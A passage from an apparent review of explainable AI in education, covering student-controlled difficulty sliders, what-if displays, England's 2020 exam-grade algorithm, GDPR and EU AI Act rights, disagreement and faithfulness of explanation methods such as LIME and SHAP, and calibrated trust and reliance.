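Correcting the record is clearly the best remedy here, because the error is in the record. But someone can do this only if they know that the late videos lowered the estimate, so this remedy depends on an explanation. A tutor who knows Lena can dismiss the warning without one, for instance by using Moodle's "Not applicable" button.

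### Steering the difficulty of exercises

Recommended exercises are the safest thing to let students control, since a bad choice wastes only a few minutes. Ooge and colleagues added a slider to their Belgian maths platform that let pupils ask for easier or harder exercises after every two. This lowered or raised the pupil's rating by up to 10%. They also added a line chart showing how the rating had changed, first because of the pupil's answers and then because of the slider.

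A ten per cent change is large on this scale. For a pupil rated 1500, the hardest setting adds 150 points, about three times what she gains from a correct answer. The platform then looks for exercises rated about 1503 instead of 1353. If her real level is still 1500, her chance of answering correctly falls from 70% to about 50%. The easiest setting would raise it to about 85%.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 pupils aged 12 to 17 to use the platform alone, with the slider, or with the slider and the chart. The pupils solved six exercises and then answered 31 questions on a seven-point scale. Five didn't complete the questionnaire, so the results cover 71. The table shows the differences between the groups' average ratings, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant.

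| | Slider, compared with neither | Slider and chart, compared with neither | Slider and chart, compared with slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (one question) | 0.00 | 0.78* | 0.78* |
| Trust (average of several measures) | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.40* |
| How transparent the platform seemed | 0.29 | 1.04* | 0.74* |

The slider alone made no significant difference to anything in the questionnaire. Pupils who had it did not report more control than pupils who didn't, perhaps because the questions about control were too vague. Trust rose when pupils could see the slider's effect. This fits the view that people need both the power to change a result and some sign that the change has registered. Ooge and colleagues cite earlier research on news recommendations in which users suspected that their controls were an illusion.

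However, pupils may simply have enjoyed watching the line on their chart rise, since most pupils' ratings went up during the session. That would explain why the group with the chart rated the platform as more benevolent but not as more competent.

The experiment found no significant effect on skill. Ratings rose by 58 points on average with neither addition, 101 with the slider and 135 with both. Some of the rise in the two slider groups came from pupils moving the slider, mostly upwards. Without those changes, the groups gained 60 and 98 points, and neither gain was significantly larger than 58. Six exercises are also too few to show much learning.

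Pupils used the slider sensibly, often asking for harder work after doing well on a pair of exercises and rarely after doing badly. But nothing depended on their ratings. Ooge and colleagues warn that if teachers used the ratings for assessment, a pupil could lower hers to get more answers right, or raise it to impress an inattentive teacher. The design makes this worse because the slider changes the platform's estimate of what a pupil knows, so a pupil who wants easier exercises only because she is tired has to rate herself as worse at maths.

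### Seeing the effect of a choice before making it

The chart showed pupils what the slider had done after they moved it, whereas a what-if display shows the likely result beforehand. *Interactive and Explainable Advising Dashboard Opens the Black Box of Student Success Prediction* (Scheers and De Laet, 2021) presents one designed for conversations between students and study advisers, who can change the inputs together and see how the prediction changes. The adviser's presence matters because, when Lena raises her quiz attempts on the screen and sees her estimate go up, the adviser can ask what has stopped her from doing the quizzes and warn her against just clicking through them.

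*Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) describes a display for pupils who practise at home without an adviser. The researchers developed it in four small studies with 28 people, 12 of them pupils and the rest teachers, education experts and software professionals. Early versions also explained why the platform had chosen certain exercises, by plotting every exercise as a dot along a line of rising difficulty. All six pupils who tried this plot found it unclear at first. One thought the dots were other pupils and came up with a plausible but wrong theory of how the platform chose exercises.

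The teachers and experts doubted that pupils needed the plot, since pupils had to do the exercises anyway. They wanted it for themselves, to follow pupils' progress, find faulty exercises and answer parents who asked why their child had been given different work. The researchers therefore removed it from the pupils' screen and kept the what-if display, which showed the level a pupil would reach by getting the next series right. In the final version, the slider sets only the difficulty of the next series, so a tired pupil can choose easier exercises without changing the estimate of her mastery.

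Another six pupils, all in seventh grade, tried the slider with the what-if display and with short encouraging messages that recommended harder work. Five liked the what-if display best, but the study did not measure learning. One pupil who had meant to choose easier exercises chose slightly harder ones after reading a message, while another read the advice and chose easier ones to avoid more mistakes. The display showed only the best case, which might discourage pupils who keep falling short of it.

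A related study suggests that the choice of cases matters. In *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025) interviewed six American middle-school students about mock-ups of a homework app for linear equations. In some versions the software chose the next problem, in some the student chose it, and in others the student chose a skill and the software found a problem for it. Each version came with and without a what-if display, which showed how the student's mastery bars would change in the worst, usual and best case.

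Students tended to pick their weakest skills when they saw only the mastery bars, but the what-if display drew them to skills they had almost mastered and could finish quickly. Four of the six often chose skills to avoid a drop in their bars. One expected to "never select that [skill] again" if the display predicted a drop.

The app used Bayesian knowledge tracing, and the settings from the earlier example show how the worst case could mislead such a student. After one right answer, her estimate is 0.79. Another right answer would raise it to 0.95, the mastery threshold, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.42. The possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, so she might well avoid the exercise. But under the same model she has a 75% chance of getting it right, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.82, slightly above her current 0.79. All six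 students said they found the usual case the most helpful, which seems right.

The students were describing what they intended to do with an app that did not exist. They all saw the designs in the same order, so the shift from weak skills to nearly finished ones may partly reflect practice with the screens. Two students also misread the cases at first, thinking "worst" meant the topics they were worst at.

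### What teachers and students each want to decide

Some researchers have asked teachers and students about the same situations, to see whether one design could suit both. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) showed eight storyboards separately to 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany. The storyboards covered who chooses the work, who sees the data, who decides when a student gets help and who forms the groups. For each decision, one storyboard left it to the student and another left it to the software, and every storyboard had both a good and a bad ending.

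| | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing work | Want a say, but expect some classmates to pick whatever is easiest | Think choice motivates, but expect the same |
| Overruling the software | Want teachers to guide and correct choices | Want to be able to change what it assigns |
| Forming groups | Want to work with people they get on with | Worry that some members will not contribute |
| Sharing data | Want to decide who sees it, and would mostly share it only with teachers | Want access, and fear that weaker students would opt out |
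| Trust | Trust teachers more than software | Suspect that students trust software more |

The last row matters in practice because a teacher who thinks students regard the computer as fairer than she is may hesitate to overrule it, even though her students would welcome her doing so. Data sharing involves a real conflict of interest that better communication won't entirely remove. One teacher thought a student might work under less pressure if he didn't know the software would notify her.

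Most people in German schools had not used such software, so these are reactions to drawings. The method also hides some disagreements, because the researchers matched each student theme with a similar or opposing teacher theme and discarded student themes that had no match. A student worry that no teacher had thought of would not appear in the results.

Both groups wanted teachers to make the final decision, but it's less clear that teachers need an explanation to make it. Borchers and colleagues cite a study of software that writes wrong answers for multiple-choice questions. When the software performed badly, teachers preferred their own knowledge of the subject to its explanations. An explanation has more to add when a teacher is given a dropout probability, because she can't judge it just by reading it, as she can a multiple-choice question.

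### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam grades in 2020 show what can happen when an institution publishes its method but gives individuals little power to challenge the result. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had schools submit the grade that teachers expected for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes it set the teachers' grades aside. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get and handed them out in order of rank. In outline, a school's share of a given grade was

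P = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. q is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade, based on their earlier exam results, and p is the same figure for the recent students. r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record.

A hypothetical class has 20 students, at a school where 10% of students usually get the top grade. If q is 12%, p is 8% and r is 0.9, the share getting the top grade becomes 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6%, or about three students. The student her teacher ranked fourth gets the next grade down, regardless of the quality of her own work.

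Ofqual published all this on results day in a report of more than 300 pages. The formula is short and a determined reader could follow it, so people who favour readable models would rate it well. But it gave the fourth student no reason that was about her. An honest explanation would have been that three classmates ranked above her and that too few of the school's earlier students had got top grades. She could do nothing about either and had no right to appeal against her rank. Schools could appeal on limited grounds, such as the use of wrong data.

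The calculated A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than the teachers' grades in about 39% of cases. Students protested, and after four days the government and Ofqual let everyone keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. This nationwide override inflated grades, because many teachers had been generous. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%.

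### The right to contest a decision

The students of 2020 already had legal rights on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, still covered England that summer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance when people have explicitly consented, but they can then still demand human review, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

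The word "solely" excludes many decisions in which a person takes part. Ofqual argued that its model made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Lena's college could say the same about her warning, since a tutor reads it before anything happens. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A college whose staff almost always follow the model's list might therefore fall under Article 22, although no ruling has settled this for education.

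In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court decided what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to get her result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

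Under the ruling, the purpose of an explanation is to let a person contest a decision, which they cannot do without knowing what it was based on. The ruling also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, such as the one about Lena's on-time viewing. Ofqual's 300 pages would probably not have met the ruling's standard on their own.

Lena also has a right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data corrected. The college might reply that its log is accurate, since it records only that she did not stream the videos. The mistake is treating that as a sign of how she studied, and the right to correct data does not clearly cover that mistake.

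### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act treats four uses in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into an institution, evaluating what students have learned (including when the results are used to steer their learning), assessing the level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret, disregard and reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires schools and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

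Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a person made the decision with the system's help. It does not include a right to have the decision changed, so a student whose teacher used scoring software could learn how her grade came about but would still depend on the school's own appeals procedure to change it.

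Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them shortly before then.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15, 16 and 22 | May 2018 |
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
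| Human oversight of high-risk systems in education (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 is in a part of the Act that the amendment did not postpone, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a student can rely on it today. Systems already in use before December 2027 are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. That probably includes much of the software in state schools, while a private college could keep using an old system for longer.

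The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management. For now, then, the GDPR gives students their strongest legal protection, though that protection is weakest where a person nominally makes the decision.

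A school does not have to wait for the new dates to act. Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) wrote *Explainable AI in education* as guidance for the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community, before the dates moved. They advise head teachers buying software to ask the supplier for its documentation and an explanation of how the system behaves as a whole. Teachers who use the software for grading need an explanation of each student's grade, and should tell students which factors counted, such as the rubric and its weightings. The school should also decide who is responsible for mistakes and how staff will correct them.

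A student who wants to contest her grade needs to know which part of her essay scored badly and who will read it again. A list of rubric weightings would not help her.

### The cost of control

Critics of this fourth view reply that control takes time. In the warning system that Kieser and colleagues invented, 80 of 1,000 students received a warning, and 50 of those warnings were false alarms. If a tutor spent ten minutes checking each warned student's record and hearing the student's side, the reviews would take more than 13 hours, including over eight hours on false alarms. A college that promises reviews without giving tutors time to do them is offering something close to a placebo explanation.

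Overriding a system also takes skill, and it can make the results worse. In Khalid and colleagues' study, simulated students needed half as many exercises when teachers took over from the neural network, but somewhat more when teachers took over from Bayesian knowledge tracing. Overriding therefore helps most when the system is weak, but teachers often cannot tell whether theirs is. Students may be even less sure, as Mabbott and Bull found when they let students overwrite the system's estimates of them.

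Teachers worry most that students will choose easy work. One German teacher predicted that students would practise what they could already do, collect praise and learn nothing, and students said much the same about their classmates. Borchers and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they would pick easier skills when tired or lazy. However, the Belgian pupils mostly asked for harder exercises, and theirs is the only evidence here of what students actually did. That was during a single lesson, in a study their teacher had agreed to, and pupils might choose differently over a month of homework.

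Sharing control between students and software would limit the damage. The students in Borchers and colleagues' study were mostly content to choose a skill and let the software pick the problem, and one thought the tutor should step in if somebody kept choosing sums like 1 + 1. This compromise suits practice but makes little sense for an exam grade, where a student has nothing to control and needs a person with the authority to change the result. Texas offers that through its human rescore, but the possible fee may deter the poorest families.

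## Do the explanations report what the model does?

Anyone who contests a prediction must start from the reasons given for it, so those reasons need to be true. Lena reads that she has a 0.40 probability of passing and that missed quizzes are the main reason. She will probably read this as one claim, but it can contain three, each of which needs different evidence.

The first claim, about the model, is that Lena's quiz count lowered its output more than anything else did. The college can check this by running the model with other values. The second, about the data, is that about 40% of students with records like hers pass, which the college can compare with past results. The third, about Lena herself, is that she would be more likely to pass if she did more quizzes. The screen may not state this claim, but it is the one she cares about, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

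### Accurate explanation, useless advice

In the table of Lena's outputs, a typical quiz count would raise her estimate from 0.40 to 0.60. Suppose past results match both estimates exactly. The college finds 300 former students who watched videos as late and studied as irregularly as she did. Half attempted few quizzes, and 40% of them passed. The other half attempted a typical number, and 60% of them passed. The log does not record how well prepared the students were when the course began.

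| Preparation | Few quizzes | Typical number of quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 of 50 passed (80%) | 80 of 100 passed (80%) |
| Poor | 20 of 100 passed (20%) | 10 of 50 passed (20%) |
| All students | 60 of 150 passed (40%) | 90 of 150 passed (60%) |

In this invented class, quizzes have no effect on whether students pass. Well-prepared students attempt more quizzes and also pass more often, so the quiz count still predicts the result. The explanation is faithful and the model fits the data, but Lena would gain nothing from five more quizzes. Real quizzes probably teach something, but these records can't show how much.

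Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, list the conditions for reading such a difference as an effect. For Lena's quizzes, they would be:

- Students with the same recorded features do not differ in anything else that affects both quizzes and passing. Preparation breaks this condition.
- Attempting a quiz means the same thing for everyone. Clicking through it and working through it would have to count separately.
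- Among students like Lena, some attempt few quizzes and others attempt many.

The college can test only the last condition with its own records.

### Five explainers, the same students

Explanations of the same model can differ, although the claim about what the model does should be the easiest to establish. In a 2022 study, Swamy and colleagues applied five post-hoc methods to the same networks and students and got different accounts. The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE and the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which are both based on changes to the student's record. They chose 100 students from each of five online courses, half of whom had passed, and included some whose results the network had predicted confidently but wrongly.

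One way to compare two explanations is to count the features that appear near the top of both. Another is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the whole order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For example, if one method ranks Lena's features in the order quizzes, timeliness, regularity and another method swaps the first two, ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

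On a signal-processing course, five explanation methods each produced a list of the top five features. Together the lists contained only 13 of the 42 possible features, which is a fair amount of agreement, although the two versions of SHAP were bound to produce similar lists. The methods agreed less on how much each feature mattered and when. LIME put nearly all the weight on a few features from the second half of the course, mostly about how students used the videos. CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week, and it was the only method with clicks on quiz problems among its top features. A tutor might therefore ask about replayed videos after using LIME, but about quizzes after using CEM.

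In all five courses, the two versions of SHAP ranked features similarly, while LIME's rankings were very different from those of every other method. A measure based on the size of the scores gave similar results. In a plot of their similarity, the explanations clustered by method rather than by course. The choice of explainer therefore made more difference than the course, even between subjects as different as signal processing and African cities.

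The study may even understate the disagreement. It ignored plus and minus signs, so two methods would appear to agree if one counted a feature in a student's favour and the other counted it against her.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Learning Analytics*, Li, Li and colleagues give an example from a programming course. A logistic regression labelled one student high-risk. The LIME and SHAP explanations for her shared three of their top five features, and both ranked her 337 coding errors first. LIME's other two features were how often she ran programs and how long she spent on them, while SHAP's were highlighted passages and pasted code. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared features may be more reliable. This is plausible, but similar methods can also make the same mistake.

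Swamy and colleagues checked explanations against the instructor's map of which weeks in the signal-processing course built on which. They trained networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on a given week's assignment. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some weight to work in week 4. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME gave those weeks little weight, and the other two methods gave them only slightly more. However, a network may predict well without using the links in the map, so an explanation that leaves out week 5 could accurately describe a network that ignored week 5. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

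### Why the methods disagree

The methods disagree partly because they compute different things. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction from a reference point. DiCE searches for a small change that would reverse the prediction. CEM, as used here, searches for what must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same. All three results can be correct, but a dashboard may present any of them as "the most important reasons".

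Even LIME and SHAP, which both score how much each input contributes to a prediction, use different comparisons. In the 2022 study, LIME shifted a student's values slightly, while SHAP replaced them with values from other students. Suppose a network predicts the same result for two quizzes as for three, but a much better result for eight. For a student with two, LIME would give quizzes little weight and SHAP would give them a lot.

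Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose Lena's college starts recording minutes spent on quizzes as well as quizzes attempted. Both are low for the same students, and the retrained network takes half of the old quiz effect from each. Lena's Shapley value of −0.175 for quizzes splits into two values of −0.0875. Late videos, still at −0.115, now top the list, although neither her behaviour nor her prediction has changed.

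Random sampling and software settings add to the differences. For example, LIME lists only ten features by default, which is very few for a record of 420 numbers. If two features are nearly interchangeable, it may list one and omit the other. A college can reduce these problems by fixing the reference point, grouping related features and averaging several runs, but its tutors still need to know which question the explanation answers.

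### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Two networks can also give the same prediction for different reasons. In Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, researchers trained the same network five times per course, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. The networks were about equally accurate, but CEM's explanations of them differed widely. On the signal-processing course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and 0 in another. When the researchers kept one network and ran CEM again, the scores changed much less. With LIME and SHAP, the scores changed considerably whether the researchers retrained the network or only reran the explanation method.

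These explanations could all be faithful, because the networks may have used different evidence. But the reasons Lena sees on her screen depend partly on chance differences in how the network was trained.

The thesis also reports interviews with 20 learning scientists, including five pilot interviews, about whether such inconsistency matters. Participants rated the importance of consistent explanations at 3.7 out of 5 for a tutor with one student, 4.5 for a class teacher and 4.8 for a head teacher allocating resources. On average, they rated consistency only about 0.1 points higher than other needs, such as speed and usefulness.

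The 15 participants in the main study then imagined running a large course with help from two teaching assistants or from two models of the same design, each 96.65% accurate. The two sources first gave slightly different reasons for the same prediction, then very different reasons, and finally opposite predictions. Trust in the models fell as these differences grew, while trust in the assistants stayed about the same. One participant explained that people tolerate more error from humans. Three could not imagine two models of the same design agreeing on a prediction but giving different reasons, although the researchers' own networks had done this.

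In the second case, 11 of the 15 researchers trusted the assistant whose reasons were easier to act on. Judging explanations by how easy they are to act on is sensible when choosing what to do next, but it is a poor way to find out which one is true. The group was small and the cases were invented, but if experienced researchers judge explanations this way, busy teachers may well do the same.

The researchers tried to make the explanations more consistent by adversarial training. This technique adds slightly altered student records to the training data, chosen to make the network's error as large as possible. The simpler of the two versions they tried moves each value a small distance ε in the direction that increases the error:

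x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the error at x).

The other version takes many smaller steps. A network that learns to handle such records should react less to tiny differences between students.

Accuracy stayed about the same. On the signal-processing course, the share of features that CEM marked as important fell from 18% to 5%, and the scores varied less from one network to another. On some other courses, the variation hardly changed. Explanations from LIME and SHAP did not reliably improve, and in a linear algebra class of 214 students they became less consistent.

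Consistency would not prove that an explanation is true, because a program that attributed every failure to missed quizzes would also be consistent.

### Testing the reasons directly

Researchers therefore need tests of faithfulness itself, but these have received little attention. Of the ten reviews that Gunasekara and Saarela examined in 2024, two discussed measures of predictive performance and two covered fairness, but none covered measures of explanation quality. Gunasekara and Saarela recommend measuring the fidelity, stability and robustness of post-hoc explanations. Reviews can lag behind individual studies, however, and Swamy and colleagues had already published their comparison in 2022.

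A direct test is to explain a model whose workings are known. Li and colleagues did this with their logistic regression, where each feature has a visible weight. The top features in LIME's explanations matched the model's ranking 97% of the time, compared with 70% for SHAP. This test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because a heavily weighted feature can correctly have a Shapley value near zero for a student whose value on that feature is average.

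A neural network has no such weights to compare, but researchers can alter the features that an explanation ranks highly and see whether the output changes. In Li and colleagues' network, altering the important features changed the predicted probability by about 0.013, while altering the unimportant ones changed it by 0.002 to 0.003. The results were nearly the same for LIME and SHAP, so both methods had identified features that affected the network's output. But the network's AUC was only 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5, so even a faithful explanation gives a tutor little reason to act on its predictions.

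Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested explanations by deleting text. Their programs scored the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 in 15-minute transcripts of elementary maths lessons. Some were smaller language models trained on experts' scores, and SHAP ranked the sentences by their influence on the score. Others were large language models that scored from written instructions and a few examples, and were also prompted to list the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted the top ten sentences one at a time, had the same program score the remaining text, and repeated the test with random sentences of similar length.

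| Scoring model | Source of the ranking | Fall in score, top ten deleted | Fall in score, ten random sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the lists from large language models, but the deletion results alone do not establish this. Across all 17 models in the study, deleting sentences lowered the score by an average of 0.18 points with SHAP and 0.17 with the models' own lists. These averages are also hard to interpret, because deleting a sentence that had lowered the score raises it, offsetting the fall from deleting one that had raised it.

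Better evidence comes from applying both kinds of ranking to the same trained scorers. Deleting the sentences SHAP chose changed the scorers' results much more than deleting those the large language models chose. SHAP had an advantage because it had analysed those scorers, but its top sentence often shifted the large language models' scores too. On average, the two lists shared only one or two sentences out of ten, so a teacher would see mostly different evidence depending on the method.

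Even the most accurate model, DeBERTa V3 large, mis-scored lessons by 0.96 points on average, the same average error as giving every lesson the median score. Its predictions barely varied, which may be why deleting sentences had so little effect. Teachers would learn almost nothing about the quality of their feedback from even a perfect explanation of this model.

### A small language model that predicts and explains

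Pan and colleagues built a system that checks its explanations automatically. They trained a small language model to make a prediction, break it into parts and explain it in words. The model runs offline on an ordinary laptop, so student records never leave the machine.

Their example concerns advanced maths courses in American high schools. A conventional machine-learning model, here called the original model, first estimates how much such a course would raise each student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. The system then splits each estimate:

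estimate = average effect + contributions of single features + contribution of one pair of features + remainder.

To find a feature's contribution, the software divides its range into narrow bands, measures how the estimate changes across each band using only the students in that band, and adds up the changes. This largely avoids the impossible students that partial dependence plots can include. The pair term captures effects that depend on two features together, and the remainder is whatever the other terms miss. SHAP has no remainder because its scores must add up exactly, and Pan and colleagues wanted to record the unexplained part. In their sample explanation, however, the remainder appears only in the calculation and not in the text for the reader.

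A larger language model turned each breakdown into a paragraph. It could use only the numbers it received and some stock phrases based on the original model's general patterns, and software sent back any text that failed the checks. The researchers used about 7,300 accepted paragraphs, which cost less than $4 to produce, to train a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about two billion active parameters. They kept Gemma's existing weights fixed and trained additional ones equal to about 0.7% of the model. This took 35 minutes on a powerful laptop. In use, the small model receives only a student's characteristics and has to produce the estimate, breakdown, explanation and recommendation itself.

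The audit checks whether the breakdown adds up, whether every number in the text comes from the breakdown, whether the cited features are influential, and whether the recommendation is right. It also measures how often the system recommends the course to students it would harm.

Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the course, so Pan and colleagues first used simulated students for whom they knew the course's true effect. Only three of the 21 features influenced that effect. The small model learned either from the true effects or from the original model's imperfect estimates. About 3% of students were better off without the course in one version of the simulation, and about 27% in the other. The table gives averages over five runs.

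| Small model's results | True effects, 3% better off without | Estimates, 3% better off without | True effects, 27% better off without | Estimates, 27% better off without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true effects | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Cited features that were irrelevant | 0% | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| Texts whose numbers matched the breakdown | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
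| Harmed students advised to take the course | 29% | 100% | 3% | 37% |

The texts passed the number check equally often whether the information behind them was good or bad. When the small model learned from imperfect estimates, about a quarter of the features it cited were irrelevant. Where harm was rare, it recommended the course to every student the course would harm. The original model had already done so for 93% of them, so the small model mostly repeated the original's mistakes in fluent prose. But training also caused new errors. Even after learning from the true effects, the small model gave the wrong advice to 29% of the students the course would harm where harm was rare.

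The researchers then used a national survey of 9,167 American students. The original model estimated that advanced maths raised the chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 23 percentage points on average. The estimated benefit was greatest for students who were otherwise less likely to enrol. It was 29 points in the lowest quarter by socioeconomic status and 14 in the highest. In a test group of 1,834, 98.8% of the small model's texts passed the audit. Most failures were minor, such as a word that contradicted a plus or minus sign.

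That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from comparing each text with the breakdown the small model wrote for itself. The next table compares the two models' breakdowns for one student.

| Part of the estimate | Original model | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2289 | 0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 | −0.0463 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.0382 | +0.0383 |
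| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 | +0.0306 |
| Maths achievement | −0.0409 | not cited |
| Sex | not cited | +0.0147 |
| Maths achievement combined with school climate | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
| Remainder | +0.0201 | −0.0101 |
| Estimated effect | 0.2150 | 0.3292 |

Both columns add up, and the small model's text reports that model's numbers correctly. But the text presents the combination of maths achievement and school climate as the biggest boost to this student's benefit, while in the original model it slightly reduced the benefit. Pan and colleagues note that the gap between the two estimates is unusually large here. The models had the same top feature for 81% of students, but their estimates correlated at only 0.71. The original model recommended against the course for 34 of the 1,834 students, and the small model for none. The two still agreed on 98.1% of recommendations,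 but a rule that always recommends the course would agree with the original model just as often.

The original model may also have overestimated how much the course would help these students. The researchers adjusted for 17 characteristics, including earlier maths scores, but students who took advanced maths may have differed in other ways, such as how much help they got at home. They did not test how strong such a difference would have to be to overturn the result. They also counted students as having taken the course only if they had passed an exam in it, so students who took it and failed ended up in the comparison group. This probably makes the course look more effective than it is. Even if the overall estimate is right, the figures that make it up do not show causes. For example, a negative figure for private school does not mean that changing schools would make the course more useful.

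### Readable models face two of the same problems

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that much of this trouble comes from explaining one model with another. Lena's tutor can check the claim about the model by adding up the points on her scorecard. This is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, whose explanations a college would have to keep testing.

An interpretable model can still be wrong about the data. Swamy's thesis compared several kinds of explanation on 5,000 artificial cases, where the researchers knew which features determined each result. The interpretable models' explanations matched the models' workings by design, but they were not consistently closer to the true patterns than post-hoc explanations were. On one measure of that closeness, scored out of 100, InterpretCC with single features scored 95 and the neural additive model 87, compared with 85 for LIME and 83 for SHAP,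 which are both post-hoc methods. A version of the self-explaining network scored 65. Given the margins of error, the best interpretable model was not clearly better than the best post-hoc method.

A readable model also can't show that its advice would work. The college could easily have built the same scorecard from its data on the 300 former students in the earlier example, with three points for attempting enough quizzes. Lena might be even more likely to treat a short list of points as a to-do list. Her tutor can at least see that the card has no line for preparation and ask her about it. To find out whether more quizzes would help students like her, the college would have to assign extra quizzes to some of them at random and compare their results with the others'.

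## Do explanations help people trust the right predictions?

Until the college runs such a trial, Lena's tutor has only the prediction and the reasons on his screen, and he must decide how far to believe them. Many studies ask whether explanations make people trust a system more, and count a rise in trust as a success. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that higher trust isn't desirable in itself, because trust should match how well the system performs, which researchers call calibrated trust. Students lose out if trust is too high or too low. Tang and Bosch (2025) argue in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* that people who trust a system too much accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little ignore advice that would have helped.

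### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The table shows what can happen after the college's model warns Lena's tutor that she is likely to fail.

| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her tutor acts on it | She gets help she needs | Over-reliance: he spends time on a student who was doing fine |
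| Her tutor dismisses it | Under-reliance: she fails without help | He keeps the time for someone else |

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) traces the distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance to 1997 work on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who called these errors misuse and disuse. It also cites a review in which under-reliance was more common, though this depended heavily on context.

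Both errors affect how many decisions people get right. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share r of cases. If people follow a share o of its wrong answers and reject a share u of its right ones, the share of their decisions that are correct is

r(1 − u) + (1 − r)(1 − o).

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system will lower u, the share of right predictions they reject, and raise o, the share of wrong predictions they accept. If both change by 10 percentage points and the system is right 80% of the time, people make six more correct decisions in every hundred, although they are no better at spotting its mistakes. In the warning system that Kieser and colleagues invented, only 37.5% of the warnings were right, so the same change would lead to two or three fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Researchers therefore have to count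 people's responses to right and wrong predictions separately.

Trust and reliance also need separate measures. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) defines reliance as observable behaviour. In a study of eight students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), the students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, because it was always available and they did not have to fear looking foolish. High trust can also be a sign of over-reliance. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students who trusted a chatbot more at the end of a task had also followed more of its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.44). Their general trust in AI before the task did not predict this.

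### A false explanation among two real ones

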